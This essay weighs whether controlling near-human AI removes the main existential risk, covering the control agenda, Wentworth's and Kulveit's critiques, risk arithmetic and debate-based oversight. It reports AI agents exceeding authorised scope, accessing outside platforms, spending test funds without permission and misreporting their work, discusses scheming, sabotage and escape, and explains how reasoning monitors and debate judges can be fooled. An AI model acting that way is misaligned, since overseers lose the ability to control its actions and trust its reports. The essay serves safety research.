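# Whether controlling human-level AI removes the main existential risk

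## What the question asks and what control means

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that seeks to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even when the system has harmful goals and works against its overseers. Its proponents focus mainly on the stage when AI systems can do the work of skilled experts and greatly speed up research but do not yet far exceed human abilities. Researchers disagree about how much successful control at that stage would reduce the total danger from AI.

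Suppose a company runs many thousands of copies of such a system on its own computers, where they write code, design experiments and draft most of the company's research. The system has goals that nobody at the company chose, and it would sabotage the research or copy itself to machines elsewhere if it saw a way to get away with it. The company's safeguards prevent this, and the company gets useful work out of the system for as long as it runs. Other companies with similar systems manage the same. The residual risk is the chance that something in that world still ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Its size determines whether control is the central problem of AI safety or one of several.

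The assumption that every other company also controls its AI is generous. In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that one developer could have safe access to extremely capable AI and still face imminent disaster, because less cautious developers hold too much of the overall power or because a rogue system is already loose. If only the most careful company controlled its systems, everyone else's would add to the residual risk. Assuming that every developer succeeds makes it easier to see which risks would remain even if control worked as well as it could.

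### Control and alignment

The most influential definition comes from the control agenda associated with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Wentworth (2025) quotes it in *The Case Against AI Control Research* before criticising the agenda. Under this definition, AI companies should make sure that their safety measures "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and try to subvert those measures. The definition leaves the means open but sets a demanding test, since a safeguard that catches honest mistakes but that a deceptive system could easily dodge would not count. The same passage includes the claim that companies need no fundamental research breakthroughs to meet this standard for the first AI systems useful enough to transform research or the economy.

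An aligned AI has the goals that its developers or operators intend, and an operator-aligned AI does what its operator wants. Carlsmith distinguishes alignment from control in terms of an AI's motivations and options. Researchers in the Redwood tradition use "control" to mean ensuring that an AI lacks the option of causing a catastrophe, while safety in Carlsmith's broader sense can come from a combination of the AI's options and motivations. Similarly, a bank can rely on a cashier's honesty or on a time lock on the vault, and most banks want both.

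An AI can have either property without the other. The system in the example above is controlled and badly misaligned. In the opposite case, an AI does exactly what its principal (the person or body whose instructions or interests it serves) wants, and the principal wants something terrible. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. If the general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator intended it to, the AI has obeyed. The same is true if a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it does so. Safeguards against a disobedient general would not protect the neighbouring country, and might make the army more dependable.

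Carlsmith describes a much stronger form of alignment, "complete alignment", in which an AI shares the values that people would endorse after reflecting as fully as possible. Such an AI might well refuse the dictator. But he does not think people need complete alignment to get the main benefits of advanced AI, and developers could achieve operator alignment without achieving it.

### Levels of capability and kinds of catastrophe

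Near-human AI is about as capable as skilled human experts and can speed up research greatly, but it is not vastly more capable than people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field that matters. Carlsmith defines it as AI that is much better than any expert at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes games like tic-tac-toe. He does not require the most powerful mind that physics allows, and he does not think that large organisations already fully qualify. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: in 2000, neither Microsoft nor Brazil could have played Go much better than its best individual player.

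The boundary between the two levels is blurry. Real systems have uneven abilities, and Carlsmith expects that AI short of full superintelligence will still be strongly superhuman in some important domains. Wentworth also calls his own two-stage division a simplification. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied to Wentworth that control techniques probably reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models as well, while conceding that the phrase is vague. The question is therefore how much protection control would still give as the gap between systems and overseers widens, since there is no sharp point at which it would stop working.

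An AI is scheming when it deliberately deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals. An AI that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance is not scheming, nor is one that lies because its operator told it to. Control research focuses on scheming because an AI that hides its intentions can behave well in tests and badly later.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent world dictatorship would qualify even if it killed few people, but a terrible war would not if civilisation recovered. Many harms that controlled AI could cause, such as fraud, unemployment or a local conflict, therefore fall outside the question unless they lead to a catastrophe that humanity cannot undo.

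### Rogue AI and power that people hand over

Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in problematic ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Examples include resisting shutdown, escaping from its operating environment, misrepresenting facts that bear on safety and acquiring unauthorised resources. A loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. The AIs need not conspire for this to happen. Many systems with different goals could go rogue separately, and people could lose their influence even while those systems fought and traded with one another.

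Voluntary transfers of power do not count as losses of control on this account. A company may appoint an AI as chief executive, or a city may staff its police with robots, because it is useful. People may also come to think that AIs deserve resources and political rights. If humans hand over enough power without being manipulated or coerced, AIs could end up running civilisation without any of them having gone rogue. Carlsmith accepts that the result could be bad, but he thinks writers on alignment have too often merged the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure that things go well when AIs hold power that people meant them to have.

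Control addresses the risk of human-level AI going rogue. That leaves rogue behaviour by later, stronger systems and disasters in which every AI does what its owner intended. Better safeguards might in principle extend to the stronger systems, but no safeguard against disobedience addresses disasters in which the AIs obey.

The two problems also interact, because power that people grant to an AI makes any later rogue behaviour more effective. Carlsmith describes a spectrum of cases. At one end, a lab keeps an AI in a high-security environment and only runs safety tests on it, but it escapes and takes over anyway. At the other, people have already willingly let AIs run the companies, courts, governments and armies, and the AIs then begin to go rogue when nobody can stop them. An AI that does most of a lab's security work can sabotage that security far more easily than one that does none. Safeguards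 that are enough for a research assistant might not be enough for the same system once it commands the police.

### Three claims about control

People debating control tend to conflate the claims that it removes most of the risk from near-human systems, that it removes most of the risk from AI as a whole, and that it is worth doing. Each could be true or false largely independently of the others.

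Even the first claim, the more modest of the two, needs a qualification. Control, as its proponents define it, is meant to substantially reduce the risks from intentional subversion by AI systems. Near-human systems could also contribute to catastrophe through their owners' bad intentions or through errors that nobody notices, and control is not aimed at those risks.

Control can nearly eliminate the danger it was designed for and still leave most of the existential risk from AI. To use invented numbers, if scheming by near-human systems accounts for a fifth of the total risk and control removes nine tenths of that fifth, control removes 18 percent of the total (0.2 × 0.9) and leaves 82 percent. More generally, if near-human scheming makes up a share *s* of the risk and control removes a fraction *c* of that share, 1 − *sc* of the risk remains, so even perfect control leaves 1 − *s*. Much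 of the disagreement is about the size of *s*, which Wentworth believes is small.

The formula leaves out indirect effects, which could be large. Safe access to near-human AI might lower the rest of the risk. Carlsmith uses the term "transition benefits" for the help that well-directed AI could offer with the arrival of more advanced AI. Such AI could make the next generation safe or warn that nobody can, help deal with incautious developers, and improve coordination between rivals. He mainly has superintelligent help in mind, but he regards near-human systems that could provide some of it as a key source of hope. Access to near-human AI could also raise the risk. One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that if a technique could get work out of untrustworthy AI, companies would use it to build superintelligence sooner. It is therefore disputed whether the indirect effects would lower or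 raise the risk, and by how much.

The claim that control is worth doing requires fewer assumptions than either of the other claims. Shlegeris says that control "isn't a complete game plan", but he finds Wentworth's case very unconvincing as a reason to give it less than, say, 20 percent of safety research effort, because stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems to him robustly good. Someone could accept this view of research priorities while believing that most of the risk lies elsewhere. Carlsmith raises a separate moral concern. If AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, then confining and altering them might be seriously wrong however much risk it averts.

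### Where matters stood in late 2026

The near-human stage may already have begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic. Its report of 5 November found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the same scores fit a speed-up of only 1.4 times. OpenAI says its new GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach the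 company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Results on ordinary work are less impressive. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, none met the institute's standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that performance on real research lags well behind what benchmarks and forecasts imply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

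On this evidence, the best systems speed up research, as near-human AI should, but do not yet match skilled experts across the full range of tasks. Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. This near-human stage could be short. Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year, and thinks AIs would probably take over if that happened. This is one researcher's judgement, but Shlegeris is a leading advocate of control, and his estimate implies that controlling near-human systems successfully might gain little time.

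Developers have not yet achieved that success. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents in which test versions of their models reached third-party platforms (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has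 tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). A smaller incident is closer to the worry about deception. An OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*).

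The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's dispositions, and it shows a safeguard working, because tests found a problem and the company did not release the model. The incidents with outside systems are more worrying because they happened during testing, before any decision about release. They show that leading developers were not reliably containing their own systems in 2026. They do not establish that the agents were scheming in pursuit of long-term goals. They also do not refute the claim that companies could achieve control without new breakthroughs, since OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible for the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI cut off internet access for its most capable models before it resumed training them, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI says that this model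 is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work.

Even if developers close this gap and near-human systems everywhere stay under control, three paths to existential catastrophe remain. People may use those systems to build more capable successors whose reasoning nobody can check, and the successors may go rogue. Leaders or institutions may use obedient AI to centralise power permanently, whether through a coup or because they no longer need ordinary people's cooperation. AI systems that faithfully serve rival owners may enter a conflict, or draw their owners into one, from which humanity never recovers.

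## How much of the risk lies in early systems that scheme

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth argues that deliberate scheming by early AI accounts for only a small part of the probability of existential catastrophe. Control research targets that risk, so he thinks it mostly does little to reduce the total. He accepts much of what proponents of control say about near-human systems but disagrees with them about what comes afterwards.

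### A laboratory that wrongly thinks it has succeeded

Wentworth starts from the view that nearly all control research deals only with intentional deception, and only in the first AI systems capable enough to transform research or the economy. He thinks this research does not try to produce methods that would work on much stronger AI.

He then divides the future into two stages. In the first, developers have AI of roughly human ability. In the second, they have superintelligence, which he thinks is highly likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody solves a set of technical alignment problems before anyone builds it. He thinks that nobody currently knows how to solve these problems and that they look hard. The hope is that near-human AI could solve them, in which case people would only need to make the early systems safe and useful enough to do that work.

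Shlegeris has written that scheming is the main plausible source of catastrophic risk from the first AIs that are either extremely useful or substantially dangerous. Wentworth quotes this but considers the risk from AI as a whole, and argues that "we mostly don't die of catastrophic risk from early transformative AI at all." In his model, later, stronger AI kills people, and the problem with early AI is that its alignment work fails and nobody notices.

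The story he considers most typical involves no deception. A laboratory builds a near-human system that greatly speeds up research. The alignment team asks the system how to align a superintelligence, and it produces slop, meaning work that looks sound on inspection but is wrong. Engineers often find such faults by building the thing and watching it break, but here that test could kill everyone. The team has to judge the proposal without testing it, with experience only of much weaker systems. The team decides the proposal is a solution, and the laboratory implements it, lets the AI improve itself further, and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

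Wentworth lists several close variants. In some, the organisation's leadership never asks for alignment work, wants the alignment team mainly to make the project look responsible, or asks in good faith but then implements a simplified version that does not work. In others, the researchers fool themselves with the AI's help. A sycophantic system, one that tends to tell its users what they want to hear, supplies clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will succeed. The team may ask the AI to attack its own proposal, but the AI is likely to find arguments that satisfy these particular researchers before it finds a real solution, because such arguments are easier to find. In the variant that bears directly on control, somebody probes the AI with good tools and concludes that it is not scheming, but this does not show that its alignment plan works.

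Real development will probably have more than two stages, but Wentworth does not think this would make the plan work. The first generation of AI would still have to start a chain of successful alignment work that runs through every later generation up to superintelligence. He also doubts that control research will yield lessons that apply to superintelligence, partly because control researchers often say they do not expect their methods to work on it.

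In a footnote he discusses colleagues who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2 to 20 percent. He says many of them arrive at that range because it is roughly how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds the range sensible for that event but denies that most of the danger lies there. A 20 percent chance of disaster from early scheming would be very large, and it could be a small part of the total risk only if the total were far larger. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his pessimism about superintelligence.

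### Whether slop is the larger problem

Some evidence from current systems fits Wentworth's account. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AIs that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. These faults appear mostly on larger and harder tasks, and on tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. Wentworth had predicted roughly this pattern. When a reader asked how an AI could solve old puzzles in physics or biology and still produce slop about alignment, he answered that training rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Where checking is hard, evaluators have predictable biases, and work that appeals to those biases can score higher than good work. The post reports its author's experience, not a measured rate. But Redwood promotes control, so it has little reason to exaggerate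 a kind of failure that control mostly does not target.

The post also describes AIs that often seem to be trying to make careless work look good, which makes the distinction between slop and scheming less clear, and Wentworth's argument depends on that distinction. Slop, strictly defined, involves no intent to deceive, while scheming serves the AI's own goals. A system that hides a shortcut because training rewarded good-looking results fits neither description well. Control might catch some of this behaviour, and Shlegeris notes that it addresses certain threats other than scheming.

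Other writers have also given scheming less emphasis. *Catastrophe through Chaos* is a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its author used to expect a disaster in which scheming played a prominent part early on, but increasingly expects a catastrophe through chaos instead. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) urges researchers to study disasters that incompetence alone could cause. One of its examples is an accident at OpenAI, where a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The accident shows that serious mistakes can happen without scheming, but it is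 little evidence of how often such mistakes would end in catastrophe.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that several of his variants would defeat any technical safety research, because leaders who never ask for help with alignment will ignore a brilliant theory as readily as a control team. Wentworth replied that deep technical understanding changes how institutions behave. For example, people understand electrical engineering well enough that companies can use it cheaply and regulators can write rules around it. He conceded that other branches of safety research share control's weaknesses to some extent. Organisational failure therefore belongs in the residual risk, but it is a reason to prefer another research programme only if that programme would produce the understanding he describes.

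Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations. He still regards stopping early schemers as robustly good, and he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who would ignore them. He has not justified in detail a numerical estimate of how much stopping them matters, partly because that would require forecasting how events interact. For instance, escaped AIs might push developers into building superintelligences they cannot control when they would otherwise have held back. Early scheming would then have caused some of the deaths that Wentworth assigns to the second stage. Shlegeris also believes that control reduces the risk from moderately superintelligent systems, and if he is right, it would reduce part of the second-stage risk as well.

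Early systems that scheme could also sabotage the alignment research they produce, making it no more useful than honest but mistaken work, even if it is otherwise competent. Shlegeris thinks slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it are also scheming. He counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control's task, although most control work at the time of the exchange had focused on preventing sudden disasters. Another commenter granted that slop might be five or ten times as important as scheming, but pointed out that developers may still have to solve both.

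Wentworth thinks early systems probably will not scheme much, or will not scheme competently enough for scheming to be the main obstacle. He gives several ways this could happen. The decisive systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as clever as the best human minds. Simple measures such as reading an AI's written reasoning might still work well enough. Scheming might not arise by default, or might fail because the AIs do not fully cooperate with one another. Or the future might be so strange that present intuitions about scheming do not apply. He thinks these possibilities together are far more probable than the standard scheming story. But reading an AI's written reasoning is itself a simple form of control, so if it turns out to be enough, somebody will still have had to apply control to remove the danger.

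About eight months after the essay appeared, Wentworth wrote in the comments that he thinks scheming by early AI is unlikely, or at least easy to fix compared with other problems. He added that Shlegeris thinks the opposite and that "we haven't had that debate." The incidents of 2026 do not settle the question, since nobody has established that the agents involved were scheming.

### The arithmetic of competing risks

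Suppose, using invented numbers, that early takeover has a probability of 10 percent and that, if humanity avoids it, a later catastrophe has a probability of 30 percent. The later catastrophe can happen only in the 90 percent of cases without an early takeover, so the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37 percent. If control eliminates early takeover and changes nothing else, every case faces the later risk and the total is 30 percent. Control therefore removes a 10 percent risk but lowers the total by only 7 percentage points, because 30 percent of the cases it saves from early takeover, or 3 percent of all cases, end in the later catastrophe instead.

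If early takeover has probability *p*, and later catastrophe has probability *q* if humanity avoids early takeover, the total risk is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, and removing the early risk lowers the total by *p*(1 − *q*). The top of the range in Wentworth's footnote is a 20 percent chance of successful early scheming. At that figure, removing early scheming lowers the total by 18 percentage points if the later risk is 10 percent, but by only 2 if the later risk is 90 percent. The 90 percent case is nearer to Wentworth's outlook, though he gives no such figure. People who agree on how likely early AI is to scheme can therefore put very different values on preventing it, which explains much of the disagreement.

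A reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* added numbers to its model, with an early risk of 10 percent and a later risk of 99 percent, which leaves a 0.9 percent chance of survival. The reader supposed that an extra billion dollars for control would halve the early risk and raise survival to 0.95 percent, while an extra billion for alignment would cut the later risk to 98 percent and raise survival to 1.8 percent. The reader concluded that both are worth billions and that the model is no case against control. That follows if there is money for both. But on these numbers the billion spent on alignment raises survival by eighteen times as much, which is close to Wentworth's argument. The ratio depends on the assumption that the two fields are similarly neglected and tractable, and it would be smaller if control were much more tractable.

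The calculation so far assumes that control leaves the later risk at 30 percent, but control could change it. If control makes developers complacent or lets them build superintelligence sooner, and the later risk rises to 35 percent, the total with control is also 35 percent, only 2 points below the original 37. Control would do net harm if the later risk rose above 37 percent. If control instead buys time that people use well enough to halve the later risk, the total falls to 15 percent, a gain of 22 points, with more than two thirds of that gain coming from the second stage.

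Whether control speeds up the race to superintelligence depends partly on what scheming AIs would sabotage if left uncontrolled. One defender of control argued that getting honest work out of schemers advances dangerous research only to the extent that they would otherwise have sabotaged it. Another suggested that schemers would be more inclined to sabotage safety work, in which case control would mainly help safety. A sceptic replied that this is unclear, because a future superintelligence might wipe out earlier AIs as readily as humans, giving those AIs reason to obstruct its development. The sceptic conceded that poor work on capabilities may be harder to hide because success is easier to measure there, but nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the question.

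### Whether control suppresses useful warnings

Jan Kulveit (2025) argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control might raise the later risk. He thinks control has little effect where alignment is going reasonably well. Where it is going badly, he thinks control may reduce the chance of a moderate-sized warning shot (a harmful but survivable incident that moves society to act) and increase the chance of ineffective warnings and full takeover.

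Kulveit argues that it is hard for any single agent to take over the world. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, would not be easy. He concludes that an AI weak enough for control to stop would usually fail even without control, but it would fail in public after doing some damage, which could lead society to make companies take alignment more seriously. If the company instead stops the AI internally, he expects it to announce vaguely that its safety systems performed as designed, because a frank account could threaten the company's existence. He presents this as mostly a guess. He also exempts confinement methods based on formal proof or theory, which he thinks have a better chance of working on stronger systems.

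The example above can be extended to include Kulveit's argument. Suppose that without control, early AI takes over in 10 percent of cases, causes an effective warning shot in 20 percent and does nothing dramatic in the other 70. After a warning shot society takes precautions, and the later risk is 12.5 percent. Otherwise it is 35 percent. The total risk is 10 + 2.5 + 24.5, or 37 percent as before. Now suppose control prevents both the takeovers and the warning shots, so that the risk is 35 percent in every case. Preventing the takeovers lowers the total by 6.5 points and losing the warning shots raises it by 4.5, for a net reduction of 2 points. For control to do net harm here, a warning shot would have to cut the later risk to below 2.5 percent, or warning shots would have to occur in more than about 29 percent of cases. Kulveit's conclusion therefore requires warning shots to be common,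 very effective, or both.

It also needs more than a change in the kinds of catastrophe that remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split existential risk into two branches. The first covers permanent losses that accompany a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Its probability is the chance of such a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity suffers permanent loss if one occurs. The second covers permanent losses without any such catastrophe, including some slow losses of human influence. They point out that an intervention can reduce the overall risk and still leave the average remaining catastrophe less recoverable, because it prevents a larger share of the recoverable catastrophes than of the unrecoverable ones.

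For instance, suppose catastrophes have a probability of 20 percent and humanity recovers from half of them, so the probability of permanent loss is 10 percent. A safeguard then prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the permanent ones, lowering their probabilities to 3 percent and 9 percent. Humanity now recovers from only a quarter of the remaining catastrophes, but the existential risk has fallen from 10 percent to 9 percent. A safeguard that works best on weak AI is likely to increase the share of catastrophes that are full takeovers, and that increase alone does not count against it. To show that control does harm, Kulveit has to show that it raises the absolute probability of takeover, which he proposes would happen because warnings are lost. Sienicki and Sienicki's framework clarifies what he would have to show, but they estimate no probabilities, so it does not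 decide whether he is right.

A commenter who works on control took Kulveit's worry seriously but doubted that it makes control harmful overall. For that to be true, control would have to prevent incidents that would provoke a strong response and whose existential risk is too small to outweigh the benefit of that response. The clearest example would be a weak AI that escapes, has almost no chance of taking over, and causes enough obvious damage to alarm people. The commenter thinks this unlikely, because an AI competently seeking power would mostly do better to stay hidden and would avoid clear damage until it had a plausible chance of success. Hidden sabotage inside a company gives the public no warning. If the company does not catch it, nobody will, and catching it may require control measures.

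Kulveit expects a smoother range of incidents, from small to very large, because seeking power invisibly is difficult and even quite clever AIs would make mistakes at it. He adds that evidence may change little if it reaches only a company's own staff, and asks whether any company would shut down after catching its model sabotaging work. He observes that people in aviation often knew about the underlying problems, but those problems became a matter of public regulation only after people died. The commenter suggests that the difference might come partly from expecting AI capability to rise faster, which would leave less time for informative accidents.

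The incidents of 2026 give Kulveit some support. Systems too weak to take over caused visible trouble outside the companies that developed them, and a lawsuit and tighter restrictions followed. Fuller safeguards might have prevented both the Hugging Face intrusion and the reaction to it. It is much less clear whether the reaction was strong enough to lower the later risk, since OpenAI soon released a new model.

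To explain why partial protection can be worse than none, Kulveit compared control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but is too small for a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses close to the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. Another commenter argued that if several houses already stand by the river, refusing to build the dam means letting a flood destroy them because one predicts that other people will later build unwisely. This commenter accepted that preventing a catastrophe can sometimes be wrong if it makes extinction more likely, but thought there should be a strong presumption against planning around other people's expected mistakes. Kulveit said that he does not want anyone to create warning shots deliberately, but the commenter's objection is to letting preventable ones happen.

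Another challenge is that if escapes are useful because they cause alarm, then it should be even more useful to publish the weights of an AI that can automate whole fields of research. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The challenger expected such a release to kill many people and to make a later slowdown unlikely to work. Anyone who rejects the release on those grounds needs a reason to tolerate accidental escapes that would not also justify deliberate ones.

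Warnings could also come from AI that stays under control. A reader who reviewed *The Case Against AI Control Research* a year later suggested that systems between near-human AI and superintelligence might produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous. Control would help a little by allowing more of that research at the right time. Society would then get a warning without the damage, although Kulveit's doubt about whether anyone acts on evidence from inside a company applies here too.

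### What counts as the main risk

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as how likely early AI is to scheme successfully, how dangerous later AI will be if the early systems stay under control, and whether visible accidents would lead to better precautions. Better evidence could in principle settle them, although some of it might arrive too late to be useful. The two sides may be closer on the likelihood of early scheming than their rhetoric suggests, since Wentworth finds 2 to 20 percent reasonable.

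The dispute over the word "main" is partly about wording. Shlegeris is talking about the risk from the first very useful or dangerous AIs and Wentworth about all existential risk from AI, so both can be right. The largest risk also isn't necessarily the best one to work on next. In the example with a 10 percent early risk and a 30 percent later one, halving the early risk lowers the total risk by 3.5 percentage points, while reducing the later risk from 30 to 29 percent lowers it by 0.9, so the early risk is the better target if both reductions take the same effort.

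Even leading advocates of control do not treat AI takeover as the whole problem. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, puts the probability of takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 percent and the probability of any catastrophic outcome, including power grabs by people who then do very bad things, at perhaps 50 percent. He does not say how much of the 35 percent comes from near-human systems. His numbers imply a 15 percent chance of catastrophe without an AI takeover, which is about 23 percent of the 65 percent of cases where AI does not take over. If other catastrophes were just as likely in the cases where AI would otherwise have taken over, preventing every AI takeover, whatever the system's capability level, would still leave a risk of about 23 percent, and control promises far less than that prevention.

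Shlegeris says in the same conversation that AI takeover does not feel to him like by far the largest uncertainty about how good the future will be. He also worries about a few people concentrating power, and about people who keep their freedom but choose badly what to do with it. Greenblatt guesses that if humans stay in control and the world is about as democratic as France is now, the future will have only 10 or 20 percent of the value it could have had. Whether that counts as a drastic loss depends on the standard used. Greenblatt does not include it among the catastrophes in his 50 percent. Anyone who did would estimate a larger total risk and attribute a smaller share of it to scheming.

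## Checking reasoning that humans cannot follow

The danger from later AI would depend largely on whether people can supervise systems far more capable than they are. When a near-human system proposes a change to a company's software, a skilled engineer with enough time can read it, work out why it should work and notice if it does something else. The engineer may be slow and miss things, but could in principle have written the same code. Safeguards that rely on human review assume that a careful enough reviewer can tell good work from sabotage.

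A vastly superhuman system could produce work that no engineer could have written, using ideas new to everyone. Reviewers might not be able to understand it even with extra time, and would then have to trust something other than their own understanding. Mathematicians faced a limited version of this problem in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved famous theorems in ways that few or no people could follow.

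The difficulty of checking depends on what people ask the system for. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. This check works regardless of how the AI found the factors or what its goals were.

People can check other answers only by following the reasoning. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is an example, because a bad proof of a true theorem reaches the same conclusion as a good one. When OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

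People can check some other answers only by acting on them. The alignment plan in Wentworth's story is an example, because the only full test is to build the superintelligence and risk the result.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read it and look for signs of deception. *The Case Against AI Control Research* describes how this could stop working. If developers reach much more capable AI mainly by letting models reason for several orders of magnitude longer, the written reasoning would resemble the records of an entire simulated society more than one person's train of thought.

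Nobody could read a significant fraction of such a trace. A person who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. At that rate, a hypothetical trace of ten billion words would take one person more than 330 years. Wentworth thinks that spot checks would not help much, because the meaning of any passage depends heavily on its context, and that summarising the trace accurately would itself be a hard research problem.

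He also doubts that reading the whole text would settle the matter. Some part of the simulated society would probably be thinking about deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, so a search for deceptive passages would raise false alarms. Good intentions in the text wouldn't guarantee good results either, and he compares the system to a charity whose staff constantly discuss reducing poverty while the charity's effects are quite different. The society might be superintelligent even if each simulated member were no wiser than a person, and the members' words would then be a poor guide to what the society was doing.

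This is a conjecture about one route to superintelligence, and the charity example suggests a partial answer. Donors do not have to read a charity's minutes if they can count the wells it has dug. Overseers could likewise judge an AI by its results, but only if they can measure the results and survive the bad ones. They could also have AI systems read the whole trace, but people would then need a reason to trust those systems. Reading traces may also become a less effective way to oversee AI well before they reach that size. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning is a less useful guide for overseers.

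### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. In debate, one of these methods, two AIs argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large, complicated change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing through it step by step, and the second challenges a single step, which calls a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company is running, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

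In each round, the debaters break a large claim into smaller ones and argue over one of them, until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a human to judge. Irving and two colleagues showed in 2018 that a judge of limited ability can in theory settle much harder questions this way than it could alone, provided that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest one a chance to mislead the judge.

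Debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into pieces such that at least one must be wrong, but neither side can work out which. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. The honest debater has to pick the range where the assertion is false, which means finding a factor, so they lose despite knowing that the argument is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

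One earlier remedy made debaters write out the full argument in a form that a human could judge, which removes the trick but loses most of debate's efficiency. In the newer proposal, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. At the last step, a human judges a small piece of evidence. The prover earns a reward only if it bet in the right direction, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

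This moves the burden of finding the flaw to the prover. Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator can say that the argument as a whole fails and give each subclaim a one in ten chance of being the false one. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only a tenth. If the prover repeats this tactic, the error falls to about a hundredth, so a dishonest prover cannot benefit from a flaw that neither AI can locate.

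The guarantee holds only if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, so it does not cover a true conclusion that an AI reached by reasoning it cannot break down. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with ten indispensable steps has ρ = 10, because a 1 percent chance of error in each can add up to a 10 percent chance that the conclusion fails.

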